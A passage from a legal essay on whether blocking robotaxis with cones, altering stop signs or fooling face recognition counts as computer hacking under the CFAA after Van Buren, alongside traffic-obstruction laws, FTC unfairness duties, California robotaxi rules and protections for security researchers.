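| Conduct | Enters a closed part of a computer | Transmits information or a command | Impairs a computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering a stop sign | No | Arguable | Arguable, since the car misreads the sign but its software is intact |
| Make-up against face recognition | No | Arguable for the same reason | Arguable for the same reason |
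| Cone in front of a robotaxi | No | Doubtful | Arguable, since the car is out of service but its software works |
| Mass booking through an app | Probably not | Yes | Arguable, since real customers may get no car |

The argument that a cone transmits information is weak. If a cone does so by reflecting light into a camera, so does a parked bicycle or anything else a car can detect. The requirement of intent would protect a cyclist who did not mean to stop a car, but perhaps not a pedestrian who steps out to make one stop. The prank with the bookings fits the wording of the Act much better, although it probably did less harm than a cone in front of an ambulance would.

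Other lawyers and researchers disagree. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) argues that the Act plausibly covers some altered inputs, since a computer converts a modified image into code. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) considers liability unlikely when someone only tricks a model into a wrong answer, because no file is corrupted and the system stays usable. But its example is a paying customer of an online image recognition service. That service keeps running after a wrong answer, whereas a robotaxi boxed in by cones can't carry anyone.

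### Van Buren and the closed gate

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) narrowed the access offence in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a police database for a licence plate in return for about $5,000. His department allowed him to use the database only for police work. The court ruled that he hadn't violated the Act, because he was entitled to obtain that record and his motive didn't matter. The vote was six to three, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

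Under the ruling, liability depends on whether the "gates" are up or down, meaning whether a person can or can't enter a computer or a particular part of it. Kerr (2021), in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, reads this as settling that the CFAA is a trespass law. Someone violates it by getting past a closed gate, and lower courts face the hard question of which restrictions are real barriers and which are only "speed bumps".

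Altering a sign, wearing make-up or putting down a cone does not get anyone past a gate, so prosecutors can now make very little use of the access offence in these cases. The mass booking is slightly less certain, because the court left open whether a contract or policy can close a gate or whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can. Waymo's terms of service could therefore still matter.

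Van Buren wasn't charged with the damage offence, and the court didn't decide how far that offence reaches. But in discussing what people can recover when they sue, it described the Act's definitions of damage and loss as focused on technological harms, such as the corruption of files. That remark would help a defendant who stopped a car with cones, since cones don't corrupt files. However, the definition of damage also includes a loss of availability, and a prosecutor could argue that the cones caused one.

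Four years later, *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) still called the Act's application to attacks on AI a significant open question. The 2018 argument is therefore much weaker on access but nearly as strong as before on damage.

### The Denver decision

Denver's prosecutors have treated the trapped and egged Waymo cars as a question of property damage. "Because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime was committed," Matt Jablow, a spokesman for the district attorney's office, told the *Denver Post* in November 2026, as Tangermann reported. Jablow said the office was collecting evidence of possible damage and would work with the City Attorney's Office to find a legal way to make the man stop. The City Attorney has options the district attorney lacks, because that office enforces Denver's ordinances and handles the city's civil cases.

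On 3 December Stumpf reported that officials were still investigating whether the man had committed a crime worth prosecuting. Waymo disputes the claim that there was no damage, because it had to take cars out of service and pay for cleaning.

San Francisco prosecutors have charged people with damaging Waymo cars, rather than with tricking or blocking them. In 2024 the San Francisco District Attorney charged a man with 17 counts of vandalism over three days in June, each for damage above $400. He pleaded not guilty. The District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection with Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025) announced three counts against another man for damage above $400, and a fourth for damage below $400 that relied on his earlier vandalism convictions.

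The 17 counts imply more than $6,800 in damage, compared with about $2,000 for all the Denver incidents, or roughly $67 per incident. The Denver figure is the cost of cleaning off eggs. Cones would leave nothing to clean, so a prosecutor who looks only for damage has no case against someone who uses only cones, however long the car is stuck.

A federal hacking charge wouldn't be an easy substitute. Besides the doubt about transmission, the more serious form of the damage offence also requires harm such as $5,000 in losses, a threat to public safety, or damage to at least ten computers in a year. Thirty episodes may well have involved ten different cars, but they would meet that last threshold only if a car that waits behind a cone counts as a damaged computer.

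### Obstruction, confinement and false signs

Several older kinds of law fit a blocked robotaxi without any theory of hacking, and they don't depend on damage to the car.

Colorado makes it an offence to obstruct a street without legal privilege, which includes making passage unreasonably inconvenient. A man who stops his car in front of a taxi and surrounds it with cones may well be doing that, though a prosecutor would have to show how much of the street was affected. Hindering transportation is also an offence, and it includes forcibly stopping a vehicle that provides transport services, but a court would have to decide whether cones amount to force. A third offence is throwing any object or substance at a vehicle, which would seem to include an egg. Jablow's explanation was about damage, so it doesn't show why none of these offences would apply.

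**False imprisonment** in Colorado means knowingly confining or detaining someone without consent or legal authority, so blocking an empty robotaxi doesn't qualify. A passenger who can safely open the door and walk away probably isn't confined. The charge is much stronger when leaving would be dangerous, as it was for the passenger in San Francisco whose attackers were smashing the windscreen. The attacker also has to know that someone is inside, which a passer-by may not be able to tell at night.

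US states generally forbid defacing official traffic signs or putting up imitations. The founder in the hypothetical case would therefore break the law by altering the stop sign, even if every car still read it correctly. The rules are harder to apply to patterns designed for machines. The posters that made production cars display false signs looked to most people like logos or graffiti, so a court might find that they don't imitate a sign. The rules apply more easily to cones, because they commonly cover unauthorised devices that direct traffic.

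Some foreign laws focus on danger. In England and Wales, it is an offence to intentionally cause anything to be on a road, or interfere with a vehicle or traffic equipment, without lawful authority or reasonable cause, if the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. Germany has a similar crime of dangerous interference with road traffic, which includes setting up obstacles. Either could apply to an altered stop sign or to cones on a fast road. Trapping a taxi on a quiet street might be annoying but not dangerous, in which case prosecutors would have to rely on a lesser offence.

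A law of this kind makes it easy to explain how the stop sign case differs from the make-up case. The founder endangers people on the road, while the shoplifter deceives a camera and can be prosecuted for theft, and prosecutors don't need to decide whether either of them hacked a computer.

### What manufacturers owe the public

The CFAA creates no liability for designing or making a product with weaknesses. Pressure on manufacturers comes partly from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency that has brought cases against companies on the grounds that sufficiently poor security is an unfair or deceptive practice. Calo and colleagues found that these cases all involved exposed personal data, so a company whose robot is easy to trick might not feel this pressure.

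They argue that failing to anticipate tricks can be as unfair to consumers as failing to secure a database. They acknowledge that wanting a narrow meaning of hacking for defendants seems to conflict with wanting a broad duty for companies. To address this, they suggest the FTC could create a separate category of unfairness for products that don't resist known tricks, without calling the tricks hacking. They don't define when a product is "too easy" to trick.

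The FTC's existing legal test gives part of an answer. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that outweighs the practice's benefits. A smart speaker that bought things whenever a television asked would probably be unfair, because a spoken confirmation would be easy to add. A robotaxi that stops for cones probably would not be, since the same behaviour keeps it out of roadworks, though the company might still be at fault for having too few staff to release the car. But the test only covers injury to consumers, and many of the people delayed by a stuck robotaxi are not its customers, such as passengers on a bus behind it.

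California regulates robotaxi companies more directly. From July 2026, police can issue a "notice of AV noncompliance" when a driverless car breaks traffic rules, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*. Fox LA's *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* explains that the notice goes to the manufacturer, which must report it to the Department of Motor Vehicles. Emergency workers can also draw a digital boundary around a scene, and the company must then get its cars out. These rules give companies a reason to plan for blockages, whoever causes them, though a car surrounded by cones still can't leave until the company's crew arrives.

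### Protest, research and ordinary conduct

Treating tricks as hacking would expose people to penalties far out of proportion to the harm most of them do. Penalties under the CFAA can reach 20 years in prison for repeat offences or those that threaten death or injury. The activists who put cones on robotaxis in 2023 were protesting against a regulator's decision, and any passer-by could remove a cone in a second. Protesters who block a street already risk a charge of obstruction. The fact that software drives the car is a weak reason to make the same protest a federal computer crime. Blocking an ambulance does deserve a heavier penalty, whether the obstacle is a robotaxi or a row of people.

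The Supreme Court similarly warned in *Van Buren* that the government's reading would criminalise a "breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity", such as reading the news on a work computer. The street equivalent would be wearing a T-shirt with a stop sign on it or leaving a bin near the kerb. Calo and colleagues also ask whether someone who defaces a stop sign "attempts" to hack every car that passes, including those with human drivers.

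Researchers have more to lose from an unclear law than pranksters do, because researchers publish what they did under their own names. The CFAA has no exception for research, whereas US copyright law has one for encryption research. Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to charge people for good-faith security research, but the policy can change, and it doesn't stop companies from suing. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue people who test their systems in good faith. Such a promise wouldn't protect researchers from prosecution.

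Neither protection would or should make it legally safe to test a false sign on a public road. The researchers who tried hidden signs on commercial cars drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. An exemption could require such precautions and still protect a team that tests a car without its manufacturer's permission. The public learned from this kind of testing that a poster can make a production car display a speed limit that doesn't exist.
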